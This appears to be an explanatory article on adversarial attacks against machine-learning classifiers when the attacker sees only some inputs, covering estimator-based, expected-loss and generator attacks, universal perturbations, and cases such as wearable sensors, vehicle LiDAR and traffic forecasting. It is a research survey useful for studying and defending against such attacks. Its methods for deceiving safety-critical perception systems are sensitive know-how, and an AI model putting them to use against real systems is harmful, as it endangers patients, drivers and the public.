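# Adversarial attacks that estimate the inputs the attacker cannot see

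## Attacks on classifiers when part of the input is out of the attacker's sight

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that causes a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Most published attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole input before choosing the change, which may not be true in practice. A system may combine several sensors of which the attacker controls only one, react to a signal that is still arriving, or use records held by separate organisations. Some researchers have therefore studied attackers who train a second model to estimate the missing values from the visible ones, then use that estimate to choose the change.

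A healthcare service might recognise what a person is doing from sensor devices worn on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. All three send their readings to a server, where a neural network decides whether the wearer is walking, sitting, cycling or doing something else. An attacker who has broken into only the ankle device wants to change that decision. The attacker can read and replace the ankle measurements but cannot see the chest and wrist readings. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (2022) tests this situation on a network that uses all three devices to recognise every activity.

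### Terms and notation

The network in this example is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers covering ten seconds of sensor readings. The ankle device measures acceleration, rotation and magnetic field along three axes each, fifty times a second, so it contributes 4,500 numbers. These are the observed values, $x_{\text{obs}}$. The chest and wrist readings are the hidden values, $x_{\text{hid}}$. To mislead the classifier, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, another list of numbers, to the input. Usually no single value may change by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, so that the altered readings still look ordinary.

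The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, for example to have a wearer who is jogging classified as sitting. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Targeted attacks are at least as hard, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

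Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and parameters and can compute how its output responds to any change in the input. In a black-box attack, they can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. These categories don't cover knowledge of the input, so an attacker with white-box access to the activity classifier may still not know how the wrist is moving at that moment.

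### Why a hidden value blocks the usual attack

With white-box access, the standard way to find a good perturbation is projected gradient descent. It starts from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct class. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each input value went up slightly. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work, the attacker repeats this update:

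$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

In each round the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operation $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ then returns the result to the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, for example by limiting each change to at most $\varepsilon$. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired class and lowers the loss instead. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other method that relies on gradients alone would do much better. The procedure with full access to the input is therefore a reasonable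 benchmark for attackers who see only part of it.

The gradient depends on the whole of $x$, including the readings the attacker cannot see. An attacker who can alter only the ankle readings can fix the rest of $\delta$ at zero and ignore the gradient's other entries, but the ankle entries still depend on the wrist and chest readings. Suppose the score for "walking" were the ankle reading multiplied by the wrist reading. The derivative of the score with respect to the ankle reading would then equal the wrist reading. Raising the ankle reading would raise the score if the wrist reading were +2 and lower it if the wrist reading were −2. Without the wrist reading, the attacker does not even know whether to raise or lower the ankle reading.

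Real networks are seldom this extreme, but the dependence is general. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) derives the gradient for several kinds of classifier. In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the derivative with respect to any one input depends on the outputs of all those units. One missing value therefore leaves every entry of the gradient undetermined.

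Linear classifiers are the exception because the gradient of their score, $w \cdot x + b$, is the weight vector $w$ for every input. An attacker who knows the weights therefore knows the best direction without seeing any of the input. But the attacker cannot tell beforehand whether the perturbation will be large enough, because the hidden readings add a fixed but unknown amount to the score. The attacker can shift the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the values under their control, so the attack fails if the hidden readings have put the score further than that from the decision boundary.

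The attacker must therefore substitute a value for $x_{\text{hid}}$ before running the update on a neural network. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* notes the same limitation in the older methods it compares, from single-step gradient attacks to trained generators, because they all need every feature.

### Reading a value and changing it

The attacker in the ankle example can both see and replace the device's readings, as whoever controls a device usually can. These are two separate powers, and *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes them for industrial control systems. It describes an attacker by "disclosure" resources (the sensor and control channels the attacker can read) and "disruption" resources (what the attacker can alter or block). In plainer terms, these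 are read access and write access, and they combine in four ways.

| Read access | Write access | The attacker's position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sees the true value and can replace it | Recording a sensor's readings and replaying them later |
| Yes | No | Can use the value as a clue when altering other values | Eavesdropping on a channel |
| No | Yes | Alters the value blind | Blocking a reading, or adding a bias to it |
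| No | No | Can only estimate the value | The chest and wrist devices in the activity example |

A value counts as observed if the attacker can read it, whether or not they can change it. Computer security has long treated confidentiality, which keeps outsiders from reading data, as a separate goal from integrity, which keeps them from altering it. Encryption without authentication may hide a reading that an attacker can still corrupt, while authentication without encryption protects a reading from alteration but leaves it visible.

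Research on adversarial examples has been less careful about what the attacker can see. NIST lists six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model may have. They include control over the inputs at the time of use but not the ability to read those inputs, although NIST notes that access to data may matter even to an attacker who cannot modify it.

An attacker who can alter data without reading it can still be a serious threat, so hiding values does not guarantee safety. One of the attacks that Teixeira and colleagues analysed injects a bias into a control system's data. It needs only limited knowledge of the system's model and no information about its current state, yet it can drive the process into an unsafe region.

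### Reasons a value is hidden

The simplest reason an attacker cannot see an input is that it comes from a sensor the attacker has not compromised. *ConAML* (2020), which concerns attacks on computer-controlled physical installations, treats the attacker's limited knowledge of uncompromised measurements as a separate constraint and handles it by sampling values for those measurements. But an attacker may still be able to read a sensor without having compromised it. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the attacker can manipulate only some of a vehicle's sensors, but messages on the vehicle's internal network carry no authentication, so the attacker can read them and can record long stretches of normal operation beforehand without detection. Such recordings are useful even if the attacker later loses sight of some sensors, because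 they show how the readings usually move together.

In other cases, the hidden value does not exist yet. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers robots controlled by a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker sees only the first few frames of a run, designs one printed-style image patch from them, and must leave it unchanged in all later frames. More access to the system would not reveal those later frames when the attacker designs the patch, so the attacker can only predict them.

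Part of the input may also be hidden from the attacker because another organisation holds it. In vertical federated learning, several organisations jointly run one model, and each supplies different features of the same people or items. A bank and an online shop might assess their shared customers this way, with the bank supplying account data and the shop supplying purchase data. A participant that attacks the model fully controls its own features but cannot see those of the other participants.

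These gaps are all in the current data, but the attacker may also lack the physical model of the system. Readings from a power grid or a water plant must be consistent with one another because of physical laws. Operators rely on this in bad-data detection, where software compares each measurement with what a model of the plant predicts and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. An attacker who does not know the model cannot easily tell which false readings would pass. Teixeira and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the plant, its controller and its detector as a third axis, separate from the ability to read and write data. A replay attack needs none of this knowledge, since the recorded readings were once genuine, while a fully covert attack needs all of it. The model of a plant changes slowly if at all, so an attacker who learns it can use it for a long time, but must estimate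 hidden readings again at every step.

### The models that do the estimating

Attackers fill these gaps with ordinary tools of machine learning. The estimator, written $S$, takes the observed values and returns hidden ones.

Regression is the simplest way to estimate the unseen input. A regression model outputs a number rather than a class, so it might predict the wrist's acceleration from the ankle's. Training usually minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is the average of all the values that could go with the observation. That average can be a value that rarely occurs. For example, if the wrist is equally likely to be swinging forwards or backwards, the average is a wrist that hangs still.

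Attackers often use a recurrent network for data that arrive in order, such as sensor readings or speech. The network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier steps, which each estimate can use. A common version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra parts that control what the memory keeps and drops.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the input from that code. To do this well, it must learn regularities in the data, such as how one sensor's readings follow another's. If a developer trains the network to rebuild the whole input when part of it is blanked out, it learns to fill in missing values.

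A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained in alternation. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the discriminator learns to distinguish that data from real examples. Training continues until the artificial data are hard to tell from real data. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive some known information. If that information is the ankle reading, the generator produces chest and wrist readings that look realistic alongside it, whereas regression would produce an average. The wearable-sensor experiment trains its estimator as a conditional GAN.

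A perturbation generator, written $G$, takes the observed values and outputs the perturbation itself. Training it is slow and may rely on an estimator, but the trained generator produces each perturbation immediately, which suits an attacker who has to alter readings in real time.

### What vehicle research has left untested

An attacker may see only part of a self-driving vehicle's input, because these vehicles carry many different sensors. Besides cameras and radar, many have LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures its surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software combines the sensors' data in a step called sensor fusion, so an attacker who removes a parked car from the LiDAR data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects it.

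Researchers have rarely tested whether these attacks would survive a second sensor that the attacker does not control. In one broad collection of attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, 59 target object detection or localisation, and researchers had evaluated only 4 of those under sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar pattern in 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on road vehicles. Forty-one of the studies cover attacks that manipulate raw sensor input, and only six cover attacks on the fusion stage. Sixteen propose defences that use several sensors, but Khan and colleagues found no empirical evidence in the papers that the recommended fusion would stop the attack.

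More recent measurements suggest that the protection is uneven. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that fuse camera and radar, corrupting one sensor at a time while the other stayed clean. Strong motion blur in the camera image cut the detection score of one model, CRN, by about a quarter and multiplied the average depth error of another by five. Deleting 70 per cent of the radar points worsened the same two models' results by only about 3 per cent each. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the models relying on the dense camera image and heavily filtering the sparse radar points before using them.

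Which input is hidden therefore matters a great deal to an attacker with a partial view. Someone who controls the camera of such a system has little reason to estimate the radar input. The blurs in these tests made the output worse without requiring the attacker to read any sensor, but they did not steer the output towards a particular mistake. Steering is harder, and knowledge of the other inputs should matter more for it. The radar corruptions were equally crude, so a radar attack fitted to the camera image might do more harm than these figures show.

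Some attacks also assume a view that the attacker would probably not have. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, exploited a car's movement during a LiDAR scan. At 30 metres per second, a scanner that turns twenty times a second travels 1.5 metres during a single sweep, and software has to correct the resulting distortion using the car's estimated trajectory. False satellite-navigation signals can alter that estimate, so that the correction warps the point cloud. In one example the detector missed eight of eleven vehicles. The method is appealing because a remote attacker can send such signals by radio without touching the car's software.

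However, Li and colleagues choose the false trajectory by projected gradient descent, and calculating the gradient requires the points that the victim's own LiDAR has just recorded. The attacker therefore needs to know the LiDAR data even though they change only the trajectory. Someone who transmits false signals from a distance is unlikely to have that data, which casts doubt on whether the attack is feasible as optimised. Li and colleagues do suggest a possible way round this. A trajectory perturbation has the same dimensions for every sweep, so it can carry over from one sweep to another. An attacker could in principle prepare one in advance from other recordings, although it would no longer be fitted to the particular scene in front of the car.

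## How a perturbation is chosen when some inputs are unknown

An attacker who cannot see part of the input cannot calculate the loss that a perturbation will cause, but they can estimate what it would be on average. If the ankle readings show a steady stride, some wrist movements are likely and others are not, and the attacker can look for the perturbation that does best across the likely ones. Write $L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}})$ for the loss when the attacker adds $\delta$ to the observed values and the hidden values turn out to be $x_{\text{hid}}$. The attacker's problem is then

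$$\delta^*(x_{\text{obs}}) = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}}) \;\big|\; x_{\text{obs}}\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{obs}}]$ is the average over all possible hidden values, weighted by how probable each one is given what the attacker has observed. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the desired class, as before. If the attacker does not know the correct class either, the average runs over the possible classes as well.

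Operations researchers call this problem contextual optimisation. For example, a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand, but after it has seen the weather forecast. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) defines the task as choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost given an observation. An attacker chooses the perturbation with the highest expected classifier loss given the inputs it can see. The paper's results apply to attacks because they do not depend on what the decision is for.

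A perturbation with a high average loss may still rarely succeed. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit, so a perturbation that causes an enormous loss for a few hidden values can score better than one that changes the class for most of them. An attacker who wants frequent success needs a loss that flattens out once the class has changed. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, took the logarithm of the usual loss in their untargeted attacks, which gives less weight to images that the network already gets badly wrong.

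### Treating one estimate as the truth

The simplest solution is the plug-in attack. The attacker runs the estimator $S$ once, puts its output where the hidden values belong, and then behaves as if they had seen the whole input:

$$\delta_{\text{plug-in}} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L\big(\delta,\, S(x_{\text{obs}})\big)$$

The attacker estimates the unseen inputs once, at the start, and then searches for a perturbation with ordinary projected gradient descent. Apart from that estimate, the attack takes no more computation than one in which the attacker sees every input.

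In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) attacks systems that predict traffic from a few hundred road sensors. These systems output speeds or traffic volumes rather than classes, but the attacker again can read only some of the sensors and alter fewer still. Zhang estimates the missing readings in two ways. The first needs no training and chooses the values that keep the differences between neighbouring sensors as small as possible while matching every reading the attacker has. The second is a neural network trained by hiding random sensors and predicting their readings from the rest. The attacks did more damage as the attacker observed a larger share of the sensors, and interpolating the missing readings worked better than entering zeros.

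Zhang also tested attackers who had no access to the forecasting model and computed their perturbations on a substitute. Those who interpolated the unseen sensors' readings did as well as those who saw every sensor. Zhang concludes that when the attacker observes few sensors, the attack's success depends more on how well the missing readings are reconstructed than on access to the model. The result also suggests that road traffic is an easy case for the attacker. Cars that pass one sensor soon pass the next, so missing readings are easy to estimate from neighbouring ones.

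A single estimate is enough in theory when the loss is linear in the hidden values. The average of a linear function equals the function at the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}}) \mid x_{\text{obs}}\big] = L\big(\delta,\, \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{hid}} \mid x_{\text{obs}}]\big)$$

and the attacker needs only the mean. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, single out this case because it reduces the whole estimation problem to ordinary regression. The loss of a neural network is not linear in its inputs, so for most classifiers the plug-in attack is an approximation.

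Bertsimas and Kallus show how the approximation can fail in a simulated shipping problem. A company stocks five warehouses before it knows the demand at twelve locations, but it can observe three quantities related to that demand. As the company collected more past data, plans based on the single best prediction of demand stopped improving well short of the optimum, because they didn't account for the remaining uncertainty. When Bertsimas and Kallus made the observed quantities useless for predicting demand, these plans did much worse than plans that ignored the observations, which still allowed for the full range of possible demand. When the observations determined demand exactly, plans based on the single best prediction beat most of the alternatives.

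### Averaging over many possible values

In the expected-loss attack, the estimator supplies many plausible versions of the hidden values instead of one. Call them $x_{\text{hid}}^{(1)}, \dots, x_{\text{hid}}^{(N)}$. In each round the attacker computes the gradient for every version and takes the average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\delta\, L\big(\delta,\, x_{\text{hid}}^{(i)}\big)$$

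The attacker then takes a small step in the direction of $\bar g$ and returns $\delta$ to the allowed set, as in the usual attack. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so this procedure directly optimizes the average loss, which is the attacker's objective. The effects of a change that helps for half of the versions and hurts equally for the other half cancel out, leaving the part of the gradient common to the versions.

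The versions of the unknown inputs may come from a conditional GAN like the one in the wearable-sensor experiment. An attacker with good recordings may not need a generative model. One method of Bertsimas and Kallus finds the past cases whose observed values most resemble the current ones and uses the values that accompanied them. Here, the attacker would find earlier moments when the ankle moved in the same way and take the wrist readings from those moments. The method needs a fair amount of data. In the shipping simulation, with fewer than about 64 past records, ignoring the observation did better than most methods that used it.

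The technique comes from a different problem. Early adversarial images often stopped working when someone printed them and photographed them from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by treating the camera's view as unknown. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to the target class $y_t$ under many random transformations $t$, such as rotation, rescaling and changes of lighting:

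$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\big]$$

The second term penalises visible differences from the original image $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step, Athalye and colleagues drew new transformations and averaged the results. They made 1,000 altered images with random target classes and tested each one under 1,000 new transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4 per cent of the time. When they altered the surface patterns of three-dimensional models, the figure was 83.4 per cent. They also printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

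Replacing the unknown transformation with unknown sensor readings gives the expected-loss attack. The Predictive Attack in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022), for instance, averages over sampled future inputs. An attacker who sees part of the input has an advantage over someone who alters a printed object, because the observed values rule out many possible values for the rest. Narrowing the range is useful because Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

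Each additional sample requires another pass through the model, and the random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of $N$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) discusses the choice of $N$ for attacks that average over distorted copies of an image to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Copies that complement one another can make the gradient more stable, near-duplicates add little, and badly distorted copies can weaken it. Samples of hidden readings should behave similarly. For example, a sampled wrist movement that could never accompany the observed stride would steer the perturbation towards a case that does not occur.

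### Training a network to output the perturbation

The attacker can also do most of the work in advance by training a perturbation generator $G$. Its parameters $\varphi$ solve

$$\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L\big(G_\varphi(x_{\text{obs}}),\, x_{\text{hid}}\big)\,\big]$$

where the average now runs over complete recorded inputs. During training, $G$ receives only the observed part of each recording and outputs a perturbation. The attacker adds it to the recording, runs the target model on the complete altered input, and adjusts $\varphi$ to raise the loss. The hidden values are necessary for computing this loss, but $G$ never receives them and never outputs them. Similar observed values appear in the recordings alongside different hidden values, so training pushes $G$ towards perturbations that work for many of them. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*,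 use a generator of this kind to jam speech recognition without predicting the speaker's next words.

This may look like a weaker method than solving each case separately, but in principle the two have the same optimum:

$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(G(x_{\text{obs}}), x_{\text{hid}})\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}}) \mid x_{\text{obs}}\big]\Big]$$

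Mathematicians call this the interchangeability principle, and *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) restates it in a general form. If $G$ can be any function, its output for one observation does not restrict its output for another. The best $G$ therefore gives the best perturbation for each observation.

A real network has a limited number of parameters and learns from limited data, so it will usually fall short of this optimum. Sadana and colleagues add that training optimizes the average result over all observations, which does not ensure a good result for each one. A generator may therefore work well for common movements but badly for rare ones. Its advantage is speed. One trained by Poursaeed and colleagues produced a perturbation for an image in 0.28 milliseconds.

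Attackers who keep a separate estimator face another difficulty, because training usually rewards accurate estimates, while the attacker ultimately wants perturbations that work. *Data-Driven Contextual Optimization with Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) warns that small prediction errors can lead to much worse decisions when one model predicts and a separate procedure then optimises. The estimator might reproduce the chest readings in fine detail, though they barely affect the attack, and make small errors in the one wrist reading that decides whether it succeeds. Sadana and colleagues describe a remedy they call integrated learning and optimisation, which trains the predictive model on the quality of the final decision. For an attacker, this would mean judging the estimator by how well the resulting perturbations work.

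### Seeing everything and seeing nothing

The clairvoyant attack chooses the best perturbation for each complete input, so no attacker with the same access to the model and the same limit $\varepsilon$ can do better. At the other extreme, a universal perturbation is a single fixed $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input without looking at any of them. An attack that makes the best possible use of the observed values lies between these two limits:

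$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[L(\delta, x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}}) \mid x_{\text{obs}}]\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(\delta, x)\Big]$$

Here $L(\delta, x)$ is the same loss, written for the complete input $x$. The inequalities hold because an attacker can always ignore information, but they apply only to optimal perturbations. A careless plug-in attack can do worse than the universal one, just as the plug-in plans in the shipping problem did worse than plans that ignored the observations.

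The distance between the limits gives a useful scale. Bertsimas and Kallus define a coefficient that is 0 for a decision no better than ignoring the observation and 1 for a decision as good as perfect foresight. In terms of attack success rates $s$, it would be

$$P = \frac{s_{\text{attack}} - s_{\text{universal}}}{s_{\text{clairvoyant}} - s_{\text{universal}}}$$

In the original shipping problem, no method could have reached more than 0.46 with the available observations.

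In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation to use on many images by going through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest further change that would take that image across the decision boundary, then scaled the total back to the size limit. The limit was a change of at most 10 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. They built perturbations for six networks, and these changed the predicted class of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 new images, depending on the network.

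In one test, a universal perturbation fooled a network on 85 per cent of images, while a random perturbation of the same size fooled it on 10 per cent. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the direction of the shortest path from each image to the decision boundary. These directions had a lot in common. A random perturbation built from the 100 most important shared directions fooled the network on 38 per cent of new images. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the shortest paths run along the same line. Deep networks are evidently closer to that case than one might expect, so an attacker often knows roughly which direction to perturb an input before seeing it.

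Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators with and without the image as input, under the same limit on pixel changes. The table gives the share of images for which the network's prediction changed or, in the targeted case, became the chosen class.

| Network and goal | Without seeing the image | Seeing the image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 80.1% | 84.1% |
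| Inception-v3, untargeted | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, targeted | 52.0% | 89.1% |

On Inception-v3, when the attacker could not see the image, the success rate fell by about 16 percentage points for the untargeted attack and about 37 for the targeted attack. One reason may be that universal perturbations tend to push images into a few dominant classes, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed. This makes other classes harder to target, but it doesn't hinder an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class.

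On VGG-16, the generator that sees the image did worse than the universal perturbation, although it could have ignored the image and output the same perturbation. This shows that a trained generator can fall short of its theoretical optimum. Small differences between attacks with more and less information may therefore reflect the training more than the value of the information.

More recent work has found that fixed perturbations succeed in some settings and fail in others. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports a single perturbation, created from a modest set of images, that works across several models for analysing tissue images, while random noise of the same magnitude has almost no effect. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) reports that perturbations chosen without regard to the scene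 work poorly when a model reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several views. The output of such a model depends on how the images fit together, which a fixed pattern cannot take into account.

### A hidden value that only changes how far to push

A classifier with two inputs shows more precisely what the attacker loses when one input is unknown. Suppose the class is positive when $x_1 + x_2$ is above zero and negative otherwise. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The attacker sees that $x_1 = 1$, cannot see $x_2$, and wants to make the class negative by lowering $x_1$.

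Given $x_1 = 1$, the hidden value has a mean of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. The score therefore averages 1.8 before the attack. If the attacker lowers $x_1$ by $s$, the probability of success is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - 1.8}{0.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A plug-in attacker assumes that $x_2$ is exactly 0.8, concludes that a shift of 1.8 will do, and succeeds half the time. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, the attacker needs a shift of $1.8 + 1.645 \times 0.6$, or about 2.79.

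An attacker who could see $x_2$ would choose a different shift each time, just large enough for the actual value, and these shifts would also average 1.8. An attacker who cannot see $x_2$ therefore needs an extra shift of about 1, which would fall to about 0.5 if the correlation were 0.95. The plug-in attack goes wrong here even though the score is linear in $x_2$, because success depends on whether the score crosses a threshold, and that is not linear. The attacker therefore needs to know the spread as well as the mean.

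Because the classifier is linear, the attacker knows which way to shift $x_1$ without seeing $x_2$. An attacker who can shift $x_1$ by up to a fixed limit, and has no reason to shift it less, will shift it by the full amount. A clairvoyant attacker, who also sees $x_2$, can do no better. Hiding $x_2$ therefore protects the defender only against an attacker who wants to keep the change small to avoid notice.

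### A target that depends on the hidden value

Now let the class be positive when the product $x_1 x_2$ is positive, with the same two distributions and the same correlation. If the attacker can reverse the sign of $x_1$, the class changes whatever $x_2$ is. An untargeted attack is therefore just as effective when $x_2$ is hidden.

An attacker who wants the class to be positive has to give $x_1$ the same sign as $x_2$. Because of the correlation, the best guess is that $x_2$ already has the sign of $x_1$, which is correct with probability

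$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.8)}{\pi} \approx 0.80$$

The attacker's best option is therefore to leave $x_1$ alone, which keeps the class positive 80 per cent of the time, the same as without an attack. The attacker gains more when the goal is to make the class negative. Reversing $x_1$ every time raises the share of negative results from 20 to 80 per cent, but the attacker cannot change the remaining 20 per cent without some knowledge of $x_2$.

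These figures are averages, and some observations are much more informative than others. The two signs agree with a probability of 91 per cent when $x_1$ is 1, but only 55 per cent when it is 0.1. Sampling more values of $x_2$ would not help, because the plug-in estimate already has the likelier sign, and an attacker who sees only $x_1$ cannot do better than that.

However, the classifier's output could supply the missing information. If the attacker can see that the current class is negative, they know that the signs differ and can reverse $x_1$ with certainty. A defender who hides an input but publishes the classifier's output may therefore reveal the part of the input that the attacker needs.

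### An estimate that matches no possible case

The plug-in attack can fail completely when the hidden value has two distinct possibilities. Suppose a hidden value $h$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the observed values are, and a perturbation works only if it is within 0.2 of $0.9h$. A plug-in attacker substitutes the mean of $h$, which is 0, and so chooses $\delta = 0$. This is 0.9 away from both $0.9$ and $-0.9$, so the attack never succeeds.

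An attacker who samples $h$ finds both possible values and can choose a $\delta$ that works for one of them. Any $\delta$ between 0.7 and 1.1 succeeds when $h$ is $+1$, which is half the time. No attacker can do better without more information, whereas one who knows $h$ always succeeds. The same problem arises with the wrist that is equally likely to be swinging forwards or backwards.

Sampling alone is not enough, because the choice of loss matters too. If the attacker measures failure by the squared distance from the right perturbation, the average over the two cases is

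$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - 0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta + 0.9)^2 = \delta^2 + 0.81$$

which is smallest at $\delta = 0$. Averaging the gradients of this loss leads straight back to the perturbation that never works, and a generator trained on it would learn the same useless answer. The attacker needs a loss that flattens out far from the right value, so that giving up on one case costs little. Even then, the two gradients cancel exactly at $\delta = 0$, and the search has to start somewhere else.

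The attacker can instead draw one plausible value of $h$ at random and treat it as the truth, which takes less computation. This also succeeds half the time when the two values are equally likely. If $h$ were $+1$ with probability 0.7, an attacker using the expected-loss attack would always assume $+1$ and succeed 70 per cent of the time. The single draw would succeed only when it matched the true value, with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

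### What makes a hidden value matter

For small uncertainties, one formula covers both the sum and the product. Let $m$ be the mean of the hidden values given the observed ones. The gradient that the attacker would follow if they knew the true hidden values is approximately

$$\nabla_\delta L(\delta, x_{\text{hid}}) \approx \nabla_\delta L(\delta, m) + H\,(x_{\text{hid}} - m)$$

where the matrix $H$ records how much each hidden value changes the effect of each value under the attacker's control. The last term is the attacker's error, and it is large only if $H$ and the remaining uncertainty about $x_{\text{hid}}$ are both large. When the score is a sum, $H$ is zero and the direction is always right. When it is a product and $x_1 = 1$, the derivative of the score with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The attacker's direction is then usually right,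 but by no means always.

A defender therefore gains little by hiding an input that the classifier just adds to the others, or one that the attacker can predict accurately. The best input to hide is one that interacts strongly with the exposed inputs but correlates weakly with them. Strong correlation between sensors makes a system easier to check for faults, but it also makes hidden readings easier to guess.

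Which inputs the attacker knows can matter as much as how many. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attackers tried to move a model's numerical prediction to 3 while knowing only 7 of its 11 features. They typically missed by 0.43 when they knew the seven most predictive features and by 1.36 when they knew the seven least predictive. Missing information may not account for the whole gap. If the attackers could alter only the features they knew, those with the less predictive features would have had less power to move the prediction even with full information.

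The formula fails when the hidden value could be any of several distinct values, because it describes the loss only near the mean. A low average error then doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. For example, if the hidden value is either $+1$ or $-1$, always estimating 0 gives the lowest possible average squared error but doesn't help the attacker. Guessing randomly between $+1$ and $-1$ doubles that error, but the attack works half the time.

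## Estimating sensors the attacker cannot read

*On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features* (Tsunoda, 2021), a master's thesis at Osaka University, used images in place of readings from several sensors because there were no suitable public data from real sensors. The images came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Tsunoda divided each image into a grid of nine blocks and let the attacker read and rewrite only one. The other eight represented sensors that the attacker had not compromised.

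The attacker in this experiment knows the target network and has its complete training images. The attacker uses them to train a generator that takes the pixels of one block and outputs new ones. In each training step, the attacker puts the new block back into the image, runs the target network on it, and adjusts the generator to make the chosen wrong digit more likely. The attacker needs no estimator because the training images are complete. During the attack, the generator receives one block of a new image and returns the replacement immediately. The replacement can differ from the original by any amount because the loss does not penalize large changes.

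Tsunoda generated attacks for all 810 combinations of ten true digits, nine wrong digits for each, and nine blocks. The table shows how often a handwritten 1 was classified as a 7. Each number's position in the table matches the position of the block that the attacker controlled.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| Centre | 0.6% | 98.9% | 19.9% |
| Bottom | 0.4% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

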